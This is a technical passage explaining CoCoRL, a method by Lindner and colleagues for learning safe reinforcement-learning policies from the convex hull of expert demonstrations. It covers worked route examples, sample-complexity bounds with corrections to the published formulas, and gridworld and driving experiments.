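| L pays | Best safe return | Experts take L on 0% and 50% of trips | On 0% and 30% | One expert, on 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.02 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
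| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

With experts at both ends of the permitted range, CoCoRL finds the best safe policy in every row, whereas a fixed penalty of 0.4 failed in most of them. If the experts use less of the budget than they could, the agent does too. With a single expert, the agent has to take L on half of its trips even when F is better, because the hull sets a lower limit as well as an upper one.

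We can't enlarge the hull without further assumptions. For any policy outside it, some set of constraints fits all the demonstrations and makes that policy unsafe. If we assume the experts are optimal, we can also identify some policies that must be unsafe. An expert that prefers L but takes it on only 50% of trips would have taken it more often if it could, so any higher share must break a constraint.

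### How many experts are enough

Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull eventually contains the best safe policy if the experts are optimal, all rewards are linear in the features, and the new reward comes from the same distribution as the experts' rewards. The set of safe feature expectations has a finite number of corners, and for each reward at least one corner is optimal. The agent loses nothing if one of the experts has already demonstrated that corner. With at most $N$ corners, the chance of any loss is at most $\delta$ once the number of experts reaches

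$$k \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-\delta/N)}.$$

For the two routes, $N = 2$, and the formula requires 146 experts for $\delta = 5\%$. But if half of all rewards favour L, ten experts would have only a 0.1% chance of missing the corner we need. The formula becomes unusable in larger problems. Lindner and colleagues put the typical number of corners at around $n^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ for $n$ constraints and $d$ features. A 10 by 10 grid with five actions, four constraints and a feature for every state-action pair would therefore have about $10^{150}$ corners.

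They state a similar result for approximately optimal experts, but the proof treats a probability density as a probability. If experts vary continuously, the chance that one lands exactly on a corner is zero. More experts should still bring the hull closer to each corner and reduce the loss, but a finite number will generally leave some loss.

Another complication is that we usually have to estimate feature expectations from recordings. The published formula for the number of recordings needed also contains an error, because it omits the squares in the inequality it uses. For costs between 0 and 1 per step, a corrected version requires

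$$m \ge \frac{\log(nk/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

recordings per expert to keep all violations below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With four constraints, 40 experts, $\gamma = 0.9$ and 95% confidence, limiting violations to 5% of the largest possible total cost takes about 1,600 recordings per expert.

### CoCoRL on gridworlds

In the 10 by 10 gridworlds, CoCoRL stayed safe even when the goals or the chance of slipping changed. It was also safe in every run of a simpler test without movement. In that test, adding features increased the number of demonstrations required, but adding constraints made little difference.

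To compare CoCoRL with imitation, Lindner and colleagues gave another agent the experts' exact policies and let it pick the one with the highest return under the new reward. This agent did exactly as well as CoCoRL in the original environment, both with the usual goals and with new ones. A linear reward is always highest at a corner of the hull, and each corner corresponds to one of the experts. With a feature for every state-action pair, CoCoRL can therefore do no better than the best expert in that environment. If the new goals are in places where no expert went, CoCoRL stays safe but may get little reward.

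When the chance of slipping changed, the copied policies led to different visits and exceeded budgets, while CoCoRL planned again and stayed safe. Its guarantee still applies in a new environment if the agent's feature expectations there lie in the old hull, but there may be no policy that achieves this. In the corridor, for example, an agent that slips can't exactly reproduce the visits of an expert that went right from cell 2 without slipping. Lindner and colleagues allow a small tolerance around some of the hull's limits in their code, but they don't report how much this mattered in the gridworlds.

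Using fewer features gives the agent more freedom. In a driving simulation, the hull had only four features, for speeding, following too closely, colliding and leaving the road. The experts had only turned left or right at an intersection, but the agent could learn to drive straight on because the hull didn't restrict its direction. It stayed safe and earned high returns with about 200 demonstrations. With fewer demonstrations, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside the hull, and the car used a default controller that stopped before the intersection. As in apprenticeship learning, the features have to include whatever the budgets restrict. Without the collision feature, an agent could stay inside the hull and still crash.

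CoCoRL also relies on every expert being safe. If one expert took L on 80% of trips despite the 50% limit, the hull would extend to 80%, and an agent that preferred L would also take it on 80% of trips. More demonstrations from safe experts wouldn't correct this, because adding points never shrinks the hull.
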